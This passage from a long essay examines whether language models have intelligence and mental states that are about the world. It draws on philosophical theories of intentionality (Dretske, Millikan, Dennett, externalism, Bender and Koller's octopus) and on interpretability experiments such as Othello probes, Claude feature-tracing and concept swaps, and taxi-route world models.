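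But learning efficiently requires stored knowledge too. Chollet himself says that people learn quickly because of their innate assumptions about the world, since no system can learn from data without assuming something about it. Knowledge acquired later helps in the same way. An experienced doctor may recognise a new disease from three patients because she knows so much about the old ones. In Chollet's formula, whatever she already knew that bears on the new disease counts as priors and lowers her score. That makes sense for comparing learners, but most people would call her diagnosis intelligent without discounting it for what she already knew. Storing knowledge isn't enough for intelligence, since an encyclopaedia stores it and can't use it as the doctor does, but stored knowledge may still be a large part of what makes a person intelligent.

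### What the view predicts

Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data, and least accurate in rare or new ones. People also do worse with unfamiliar problems, so a fair test has to compare how much performance drops for each. An experimenter could invent a card game as difficult as a well-known one, and test whether models do worse at the new game by a larger margin than people do.

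Chollet's definition suggests that models will need many more examples than people to reach the same skill at a new task, and that extra practice at one task won't help much with others. A critic can't simply count all of pre-training against a model, because the formula barely penalises knowledge that is irrelevant to the task. The best tests therefore use tasks unlike anything in the training data. Since outsiders rarely know what that data contains, Chollet kept some of ARC's puzzles private, so that neither a model nor its developers could prepare for them. (Models score far higher on ARC now than they did in 2019.)

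Krakauer and colleagues suggest testing for intelligence by examining a system's internal activity. Monkeys and people can learn two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols, one for each of two contexts, by trial and error. As they learn, neurons in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, come to fire in an organised pattern that lets the monkey or person infer the current context. A person can form the same pattern within minutes if someone explains the task in words, which a monkey can't do. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a language model. An experimenter could give one copy of a model many examples and another copy a sentence of explanation, then compare their internal vectors. If the explanation produced the same organisation as the examples, and the model then used it to solve new cases, the model would have met one of Krakauer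 and colleagues' own standards for intelligence.

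## What makes a mental state about something

When a woman says that Paris is the capital of France, some state of her brain is about a city that may be hundreds of miles away. A language model that gives the same answer has vectors instead, and it isn't obvious how either a cluster of cells or a list of numbers can be about a city. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what makes a thought a thought about horses and not, say, sheep.

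The philosopher Franz Brentano (1838–1917) held that we can't want chocolate unless chocolate is in some way before our minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the task of explaining how a mental state can be about anything *Brentano's problem*. If minds are physical, aboutness ought to be a physical relation between a brain state and a thing. Roderick Chisholm argued in 1957 that it can't be, because a child can love Santa Claus, whereas a physical relation, such as the sun shining on a garden, requires both things to exist. One reply is that we build thoughts about unicorns from thoughts about horses and horns, which do exist, though this reply has its own difficulties.

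Mistakes are at least as hard to explain. Someone who says that Lyon is the capital of France is wrong, but a puddle can't be wrong about anything. A theory of aboutness has to explain why some physical states can be mistaken.

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever causes it. If the woman sees a photograph of the half-size Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas and thinks, "That's Paris," a picture of Las Vegas has caused her Paris thought. By this theory, her Paris thoughts are then about "Paris or Las Vegas", and she hasn't made a mistake. The theory makes error impossible, because anything that causes a thought counts as something the thought is about. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. It would arise for a model too, if a description of Las Vegas ever produced the vectors that the model normally computes for Paris.

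The word "Paris" on a chatbot's screen is about the city at least in the way that the same word printed on a page is. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) defines this *derived intentionality* as aboutness that outside agents, users or interpretive practices attribute to a system. Searle thought that computers have only this kind. The harder question is whether anything in the model would be about Paris if nobody interpreted it.

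### Doorbells and bacteria

Fred Dretske began with the way some events carry information about others. In his terms, a state R *indicates* a fact C if

P(C | R) = 1

in the usual background conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door, provided that nothing else ever rings it. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, Dretske suggested, squirrels would ring them, and the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor.

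Indication leaves no room for error, because a bell that squirrels can ring doesn't indicate a visitor. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that, roughly, a state represents C if a process such as learning recruited it to control behaviour because it indicated C. The state then has the function of indicating C, which it can fail to perform.

The woman presumably learned about Paris at school. On Dretske's account, one of her brain states came to control what she says and which train she catches because it indicated that Paris was the capital. If France moved its capital to Lyon tomorrow and she hadn't heard, that state would still have the function of indicating that Paris is the capital, and she would be wrong.

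The model's case is similar. If the French had moved their capital to Lyon a century ago, the training text would have reflected the move, and a model trained on it would answer "Lyon". So the vectors behind the model's answer depend on a fact about France, by way of the text. Dretske thought that the computers of the 1980s lacked something essential to thinking, but he told Dennett in correspondence that engineers could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, though not one that had it when first built. The artefact would need to learn, as neural networks do.

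Even so, his theory has trouble with error. Some bacteria that live in ocean sediment contain tiny magnets, which guide them down towards mud with little oxygen. If you hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. This looks like a mistake about where the oxygen is. But the magnets may only have the job of indicating the local magnetic field, and in that case they worked correctly. Natural selection favoured them for indicating both the field and the low-oxygen mud, since the bacteria find the mud by following the field.

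Dretske answered that a creature can represent the more distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. The woman can find out about Paris from maps, newspapers or a visit, so her state is about the city rather than the print in one schoolbook. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of ways to detect something is eventually complete. For a model with fixed weights, the list would be complete much sooner.

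Another problem with requiring that P(C | R) = 1 is that a state can be wrong only after the learning that recruits it has ended, and Fodor questioned whether anything marks that end. If the teacher had once said "Lyon" by accident, the woman's state might never have indicated anything in the strict sense. A model's training text includes jokes, novels and out-of-date atlases, so it is much less reliable than a teacher. Taken strictly, the requirement would probably disqualify most of what people know as well.

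### The frog and the fly

Ruth Millikan's theory doesn't require this reliability. To find out what a state is about, she looks at the system that uses it, which she calls the *consumer*, and asks what had to be true on the past occasions when using the state helped.

Her best-known example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, even though some of these things aren't food. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food to catch, and those successes explain why frogs still have the system that controls the tongue. So the state that triggers the snap means "frog food there", and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. The state has this meaning even if such mistakes are common, as long as snapping succeeded often enough to be worthwhile. Similarly, when a beaver slaps its tail on the water, the other beavers dive for cover, and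 the slap means danger even if there is often none.

Millikan relies on a notion of *function* from biology. A heart's function is to pump blood, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping it. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function, because the noise didn't contribute to their being preserved. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. In the same way, a state can have the function of matching the world even when it doesn't match.

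Evolution never selected anyone for believing that Paris is the capital of France. Millikan argues that ideas that spread from person to person can also acquire functions, and other philosophers argue that learning can provide them. The systems that plan the woman's journeys use her belief, and it has helped them because Paris is the capital.

David Papineau's version of the theory starts from desires. Suppose the woman wants to see the French parliament and takes a train to Paris. Her belief is true if the conditions needed for this trip to satisfy her desire hold. This works well for familiar desires, but the theory also has to cover new ones. Probably nobody has ever wanted to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns. The first person to want this would have a desire with no history of selection, so Papineau has to derive its content from the more familiar concepts that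 make it up. A model without desires would have trouble meeting his condition.

Fodor objected that selection can't settle what the frog's state means. If the small, dark, moving things in its pond are flies, then evolution favoured snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things equally. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait for the properties that help an animal survive and reproduce, which is why the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a sound. But both descriptions of the frog's target fit this test, because the frog got its food by responding to small, dark, moving things. Karen Neander concludes that the state means something like "small, dark and moving", since the frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value and so can't have been selected for doing so.

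Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to show that Millikan's theory can give odd results. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see red things such as the rising sun. In the valley, predators called snorf hunt at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from the snorf, so according to Millikan's theory, the state means "fewer snorf this way" and not "red". But the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and they would walk into a crowd of them to reach something red. Millikan accepts this consequence. Neander's version of the theory gives the more natural answer, "red".

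### What training selects for

Training may count as selection even though it ordinarily adjusts the weights of a single network, while natural selection needs a population whose members reproduce at different rates. Philosophers who rely on selection disagree about what it requires. Justin Garson, for example, argues that it is enough for some things to persist while others don't, even if nothing gets copied. Training seems to meet this definition, since it preserves whatever lowers the penalty and changes the rest. A stricter definition would also cast doubt on whether the woman's belief is about Paris, because she learned about the city during her own lifetime and didn't inherit the belief from ancestors who benefited from it.

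If training does select, it matters what it selects for, and in pre-training the penalty depends only on the next token in the document. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) concludes that pre-training stabilises a disposition to continue text in statistically probable ways. If the document is a novel in which Lyon is the capital of France, training adjusts the weights to make "Lyon" more likely. If a model with only pre-training then continued the novel with "Lyon", it would be doing what training selected it to do.

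Human feedback changes the standard, because people can mark an answer down for being false. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such feedback can make a model's inner states about the world. Their problem is based on one that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and looks up Chinese symbols in a Chinese–Chinese dictionary finds only more symbols. A network likewise relates its vectors to other vectors, so something else has to connect them to the world.

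Coelho Mollo and Millière think two things together can make a state be about something. One is an informational link of the kind that interested Dretske, although it can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. A model similarly learned about Paris from what people wrote. The other is a function, as in Millikan's theory. The model's *proximate* function is to predict the next token, but it may also have *ultimate* functions that it performs by predicting tokens, such as stating facts. If feedback has rewarded truthful answers, then "Lyon" is an error by the standard of the model's own training, whatever a user takes the word to mean.

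The weak point in this argument is that raters can reward only what they *believe* is true. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, their feedback would favour "Sydney". So training may have selected the model's states for matching the world, or only for matching what raters believe, which is the same problem as with the frog. A follower of Millikan could say that developers keep using feedback because it tends to produce true answers, just as frogs kept snapping because it tended to produce food. Neander's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, since training responds to approval and can't respond directly to the facts. When a program checks the model's code by running it, the feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but no such test can establish the capital of France.

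Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that a few worked examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary function of this kind. Surprisingly, they find that adding a camera may not help. CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned to match pictures with captions, was trained on a great many pictures, but its training never scored it on whether it described the world correctly, so they think its states aren't grounded. In SayCan, a robot system they also discuss, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. The robot's successes and failures never alter the language model, so putting the model in a robot does nothing to connect its states to apples. People who answered Searle by adding a robot body would therefore also need to let the results of the robot's actions correct the program.

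Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the model knows anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about edges. Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to argue that a model's words are about the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that he could be right about this without having shown that the model has mental properties.

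Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the whole approach. He thinks organisms achieve grounding through structured, "concern-laden" encounters with the world. On this view, the woman's thought is grounded and the model's vectors aren't, whatever its training rewarded. This would explain why the model differs from the woman, as would Noë's claim that only creatures with something at stake can think. But Cojocariu's view needs an argument that concern is necessary for aboutness and doesn't merely accompany it in animals.

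### Swampman

Theories that appeal to history have a consequence that most people find hard to believe. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles might collide by accident and form an exact physical copy of him. This creature, Swampman, would greet Davidson's friends and make remarks they found witty and interesting. But no process of selection or learning produced his brain, so Millikan would have to say that its states have no functions and aren't about anything. On this view, if a swamp copy of the woman said that Paris was the capital of France, the copy's inner state would be neither true nor false.

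There could be a swamp model too. Suppose a faulty machine fills a disk with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained model. Given the same prompt, the swamp model would assign "Paris" the same probability as the original. But its vectors would not have come from training, so by these theories they would not be about anything. If an engineer copied the original weights onto a second disk, the copy would presumably keep their functions, as a descendant's heart does. The two disks would hold the same numbers, so examining them could not show which was the deliberate copy.

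Defenders can point out that Swampman shares every physical property of Davidson's brain at that moment, and lacks only states that can be true or false of the world. They can also say that intuition is a poor guide here, because people could recognise water long before they knew what it was made of, and might similarly be good at recognising thoughts without knowing what makes them about things. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, notes that these theories are controversial because they make an organism's present thoughts depend on its history, but have an advantage in explaining error. On a theory that lets learning supply functions, Swampman's states would soon start to acquire them as he learned from the people he met.

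The reply shows that the theories are coherent, but I expect many readers to remain unconvinced, since Swampman's lack of beliefs makes no difference to what he does next. If the theories are right, though, two identical mechanisms can differ in whether they are about Paris. Saying "it's only neurons" or "it's only matrices" then couldn't settle whether a mechanism is about anything, because both descriptions leave out where the mechanism came from.

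### A vending machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett accepted that meaning can depend on history in this way, but he concluded that no thoughts, including people's, have original intentionality. His argument began with a vending machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state he called Q, which in effect means "a quarter has arrived". Sometimes a worthless metal disc produces Q, and the machine has made a mistake.

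The machine then goes to Panama, where quarter-balboas were struck on the same metal blanks as American quarters between 1966 and 1984, so vending machines couldn't distinguish the two coins. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, the same state would now mean that a quarter-balboa had arrived, and accepting an American quarter would be the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine had changed. Dennett thought that if the machine had gone to Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would mean nothing.

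Most philosophers could accept all this about a vending machine, since its meaning comes only from the people who use it. Dennett therefore described a more impressive artefact. In his example, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen until 2401 inside a robot that must protect you. You can't instruct it while you sleep, so you design it to find energy, foresee dangers, learn from its errors and form alliances with other robots. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, then so does this robot, however well it plans and talks.

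But people are in a similar position. Dennett borrowed Richard Dawkins's idea that organisms are survival machines for their genes, which can't look after themselves. If being designed to serve something else makes the robot's intentionality derived, ours is derived too. Natural selection has no thoughts that could tell us what our brain states really mean. Dennett held that when two interpretations of a state's function are equally well supported, no further fact makes one of them correct.

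This argument closes much of the gap between the woman and the model, but it depends on what "derived" means. A vending machine gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts. If natural selection gave the woman's thoughts their meaning, that meaning didn't come from any earlier thought, and many philosophers would call it original. The model falls between the two, because the engineers and raters who trained it have thoughts. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that depending on people explains how a model's states come to be about the world, and doesn't show that they aren't about it. A child's ideas about Paris are still about Paris, even though she got most of them from other people.

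Dennett also had a more general account of belief, based on the *intentional stance*. To take this stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this predicts its behaviour well enough, it has beliefs in the only sense that Dennett thought anything does. Lederman and Mahowald's interpretationism is a view of this kind. The woman easily meets this standard. If you suppose that she believes Paris is the capital of France, you can predict that she will look for the parliament there and correct anyone who says Lyon. A model meets it to the extent that the same supposition predicts its answers to related questions.

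According to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, critics have attacked, "often intemperately", Dennett's idea that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not. If aboutness depended on our choice, it would be far too easy to have. Dennett answered that the stance picks out *real patterns*. A pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail, and we can't make one appear by choosing to look for it.

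The theory still seems too permissive. The intentional stance would work as well for Block's machine, which looks up a stored reply to anything the judge types, as it does for a person in conversation. Defenders can say that nobody could build such a machine, so anything that passes in practice must work more cleverly. That is a good reason to be impressed by a model that passes, but it relies on an assumption about how the model works inside, so predicting the model's behaviour can't be all that matters.

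### The octopus on the telegraph line

A model's training raises a difficulty that didn't arise for the frog or the vending machine, which had contact with flies and coins. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language (marks, sounds and other observable signs) can't learn what it means. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which concerns something outside language. On their account, understanding an expression means working out the speaker's intention, and they think text alone doesn't contain enough information to learn which intentions go with which expressions.

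They illustrate the argument with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict what B will say. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building one. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", so it sends one of B's usual replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks, and she asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus could no longer pass for B at this point. They tried a similar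 question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

Current chatbots can give sensible advice about catapults and bears, so they no longer fail the bear example as GPT-2 did. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller outright, because their argument covers systems trained only to predict strings, and current chatbots have had other kinds of training. The octopus had also heard only two people's conversations, while a model's training text includes engineering manuals and survival guides. But Bender and Koller did predict that a system trained on form alone would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and it is now much harder to say what that test would be.

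Their claim about meaning doesn't depend entirely on tests. If the telegraph had carried the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", the octopus could have repeated it at the right moments, but it couldn't have recognised Paris. Many people who have never been there couldn't either, at least on an ordinary street without signs. If they can still think about Paris, then the ability to recognise it can't be what separates them from the octopus.

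Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to separate having sensory data from having states that are about things. Implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Unlike the octopus, the network would connect the word "rope" with the sight and feel of ropes. Yet it would have had no more direct contact with ropes than the octopus had, since both learned from records of other creatures' lives. Richer data would probably make the network better at talking about ropes, but something else has to make its states about them.

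### The chain behind a name

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam thought that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, a view called *externalism*. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) illustrates it with a woman who says "John is in Paris". You couldn't find out what "Paris" refers to by examining only her. In Kripke's simplified picture, people gave a place a name, and others learned the name and passed it on, each intending to use it for the same place. The woman is at the end of such a chain, which began long before she was born.

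*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this idea to models. It compares two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace its letters. In the other, a student called Luke types it after reading a one-line article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke's word refers to Peano even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. It does so because it comes from a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano.

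Likewise, a boy whose only information about Paris is that it is the capital of Italy has a false belief about Paris, not a true belief about Rome.

Putnam's examples show that the same is true of words other than names. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech, because she relies on experts to settle which trees the word covers.

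Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that models receive more than form. They receive forms with histories, and a word's history can connect it to something in the world even if the speaker knows nothing about that thing. This answers part of the octopus argument. If "coconut" on the telegraph line referred to coconuts, the octopus's word might refer to them too, even though the octopus has never learned what a coconut is. Bender and Koller were mainly concerned with what a system can learn, and they could be right about that even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about what its words refer to.

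Whether a model's word refers then depends on whether the model, unlike the ants, belongs to a community that uses the word. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle this, but they answer some reasons for thinking it doesn't belong. If membership requires drawing the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, a model should be able to learn them from text. If it requires intending to refer to whoever fits your beliefs, then Luke isn't a member either, because his beliefs fit Gödel. A more plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use the word as the community does, which a young child can have without being able to explain what reference is. Whether a model can have such an intention depends on what intentions require, and some philosophers would say they require consciousness or goals of one's own.

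*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a general intention to speak as others do often isn't enough, because a speaker may need a more specific intention to resolve an ambiguity. For example, "Paris gets very hot in August" could be about the city in France or the one in Texas, and it is natural to think that the speaker's intention decides which. When a model produces the sentence, the earlier conversation might narrow it down, but if it doesn't, a sceptic can say that nothing else will. A defender would have to find something in the model that plays the same role as the speaker's intention, such as a state that would lead it to mention the Seine next rather than Dallas.

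Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends the messages he composes in his head. He gradually learns to use it, and one day he writes, "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that his words refer to things he has never encountered. His case is a good argument against the view that reference requires seeing or touching things. But Izzy also has a human brain and badly wants to leave, which may be why we so readily credit him with the right intentions.

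Externalism is also primarily a theory about words. Mandelkern and Linzen deliberately set aside whether the model *itself*, as opposed to its words, refers to anything. A chain of uses could connect the model's answer to the city without giving the model a mental state about it, as with Lederman and Mahowald's photocopied page. Dretske's and Millikan's theories are more ambitious because they apply to the states that produce the words.

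The table applies each theory to the woman and the model when both answer "Paris".

| Theory | What makes a state or word about Paris | The woman | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited information (Dretske) | Learning recruited the state because it indicated a fact about Paris | Yes, if indication needn't be perfect | Only if indication needn't be perfect and training counts as recruitment |
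| Selected function (Millikan) | Using such states helped in the past because they matched the facts | Yes | Only if training selected its states for matching the facts, and not just for producing likely text |
| Vector grounding | The state has an informational link to Paris, possibly through other people, and the function of matching the world | Yes | Only if something such as feedback that rewards truth gave it that function |
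| Causal chains (Kripke and Putnam) | The speaker's community has passed the word down from people who used it for Paris | Yes | Its words are, but only if it belongs to such a community |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Treating the system as having beliefs about Paris predicts well what it does | Yes, but not originally | Yes, in the same sense, if the predictions succeed |
| The octopus argument | The system has learned how words relate to what speakers use them to communicate | Yes | No, if its training was only on form |
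| Grounding as lived encounter | The state belongs to an organism that deals with a world it cares about | Yes | No |

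## Whether models represent the world or only the text

A language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" might contain a state that stands for the city, and use the same state to work out which language people speak there. Or it might only have learned that "Paris" usually follows those words. Theories of aboutness give the conditions for a state to be about Paris, but researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether any of its states could meet them.

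Representing the world and representing text overlap, because most text describes the world. They differ in how many questions a single inner state can help answer. Someone who has memorised sentences about Paris needs a separate sentence for each question, whereas a state that represents Paris should help with many questions, including new ones.

### Reading a vector and changing it

Researchers can see every number in a network, but the numbers come without labels. To find out what they carry, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes one of the network's vectors and tries to work out some fact from it. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, the calculation is

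p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the vector and W is the probe's own set of weights. The researchers then test the probe on vectors that it hasn't seen.

An accurate probe shows that the information is in the vector, but not that the network uses it. Even an untrained network's vectors preserve traces of the input, and a probe can often extract information from them. The same difficulty arises with brains. Firing in brain area LIP matched monkeys' choices well, yet silencing the area barely affected their sensitivity to motion.

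Experimenters therefore also *intervene* by changing the vector in the middle of the calculation so that it encodes something else, then letting the remaining layers run. The test succeeds only if the output becomes the one that would be right if the edited information were true. Other changes in the output don't count, because damaging a network can cause them too.

### A board inside an Othello network

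Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small network on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players put black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. They gave the network each move as one of 60 tokens, with no board or rules. After training on 20 million random but legal games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

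They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but probes with an extra nonlinear layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time.

A more powerful probe might be working out the board for itself, so Li and colleagues edited the vectors. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the vector until the probe read the disc as black:

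x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's penalty for not reading the desired board, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at several layers because the later layers otherwise tended to restore the old board. They then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the *edited* board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12.

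In another thousand cases, no legal game could produce the edited board. The errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have remembered what usually follows such a board, because no game in its training data reached one.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes can read the board state from Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict Othello moves, if they classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move. Earlier linear probes had failed because they classified discs by colour. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent something.

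Othello is an unusually favourable case, though. The list of moves determines the position of every disc, whereas no text describes Paris so completely.

### Texas, between Dallas and Austin

Commercial language models are much harder to interpret than an Othello network, partly because each unit contributes to many unrelated tasks. To get round this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, using 30 million *features* (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Each feature is inactive most of the time, and many respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers traced how the features affected one another on a given prompt, then checked the resulting diagram by changing the features in Claude itself.

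When asked to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answered "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, but features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". (Claude also used a shortcut alongside this route.) When researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

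The researchers also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 other poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half of the poems investigated.

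A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the model only links words. Perhaps "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and "Texas" leads to "Austin", so replacing "Texas" with "California" would lead to "Sacramento". Two of Lindsey and colleagues' other experiments are harder to explain this way.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat taken from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using. So these features aren't tied to the English words "small" and "hot".

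The other experiment examined a feature that responds when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The feature is also active in some academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year comes next. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, the year Claude predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude apparently uses the same arithmetic to add two numbers and to work out the year of a citation, even though the citation doesn't look like a sum.

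These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the imitation network captures the original only imperfectly. Their results show that Claude sometimes works this way, but not how often.

### Counting characters nobody supplied

When Claude decides where to break a line, it has to track how many characters the line contains. It receives tokens rather than letters, so the count isn't in its input. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens and stores the total as a position on the twisting curve that Alexander described. They compare the features along the curve to *place cells*, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

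Astral Codex Ten suggests that the network's curve through six dimensions is a compromise. Placing the counts along a straight line would require the network to distinguish values too finely, while giving each count its own dimension would take 100 dimensions for a line of 100 characters.

This finding shows that Claude can construct and use a quantity that isn't stated in its input, which it would also need to do to represent a city. But the length of a line is a fact about text, so the finding doesn't show that Claude represents anything beyond text.

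### One edit, several answers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, comes closer to testing whether one state serves many purposes. The researchers looked for directions in a model's vectors that make it more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. To find them, they calculated

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

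which measures how a small change to the vector h at one layer affects the vector at the last layer, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts, so that the result wouldn't depend on how the model used a word in any one context. Combining J with the model's last matrix gives one direction for each word in its vocabulary.

They could then swap two concepts, such as "spider" and "ant", by exchanging how far the vector extends in each direction and leaving the rest unchanged. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answered 8. After the swap it answered 6, although the question names neither animal. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

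Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs. If swapping the animals worked only because the direction for "spider" includes a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In the experiment most relevant to the sceptic, researchers replaced France with China inside a model and used the same swap for several questions. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. To explain this by association alone, the sceptic has to suppose that one internal state for "China" leads to the right answer to each question, which is already much of what people mean by a representation of China.

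The swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. When the researchers doubled its strength, it worked in 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Numbers may not line up with the directions for single words, but we would also expect the failures if the model stored some facts separately.

The same work also shows that a model can hold the same information in more than one form. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal state. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Another swap changed the line length the model reported from 46 characters to 65, but didn't change where it broke the line.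 Editing the state the model uses for reports evidently doesn't change the state it uses for writing. This is evidence against the idea that the model uses a single internal picture of the world for every task.

### Good directions and bad maps

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a network can seem to represent the world when it doesn't. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are hardly ever full. Predicting legal moves can therefore be a poor test of whether a program is tracking the board.

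Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They wrote each ride as a list of the start, the destination and the compass direction of every move, and trained three networks to predict the next move. The first was trained on rides that followed the shortest paths, the second on rides that followed paths that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and the third on rides that took random routes. All three nearly always predicted legal moves, and the first found the true shortest path between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

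The researchers then applied two stricter tests. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The *compression* test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test checks whether it identifies continuations that are legal from one intersection but not from another. A perfect map would score 1 on each test.

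The results were poor, especially for the networks trained on shortest paths. Even the random-walk network failed the compression test half the time. When the researchers drew a map that fitted its directions as well as possible, some streets ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers above other streets. Vafa and colleagues also forced the taxis to make detours by giving each move a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal move the network ranked lowest. The share of valid rides from the shortest-path network then fell from 99% to 66%.

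The same study found similar problems in language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues were complete, but scored only 0.21 for compression because it often treated two sets of clues differently when they left the same arrangements possible.

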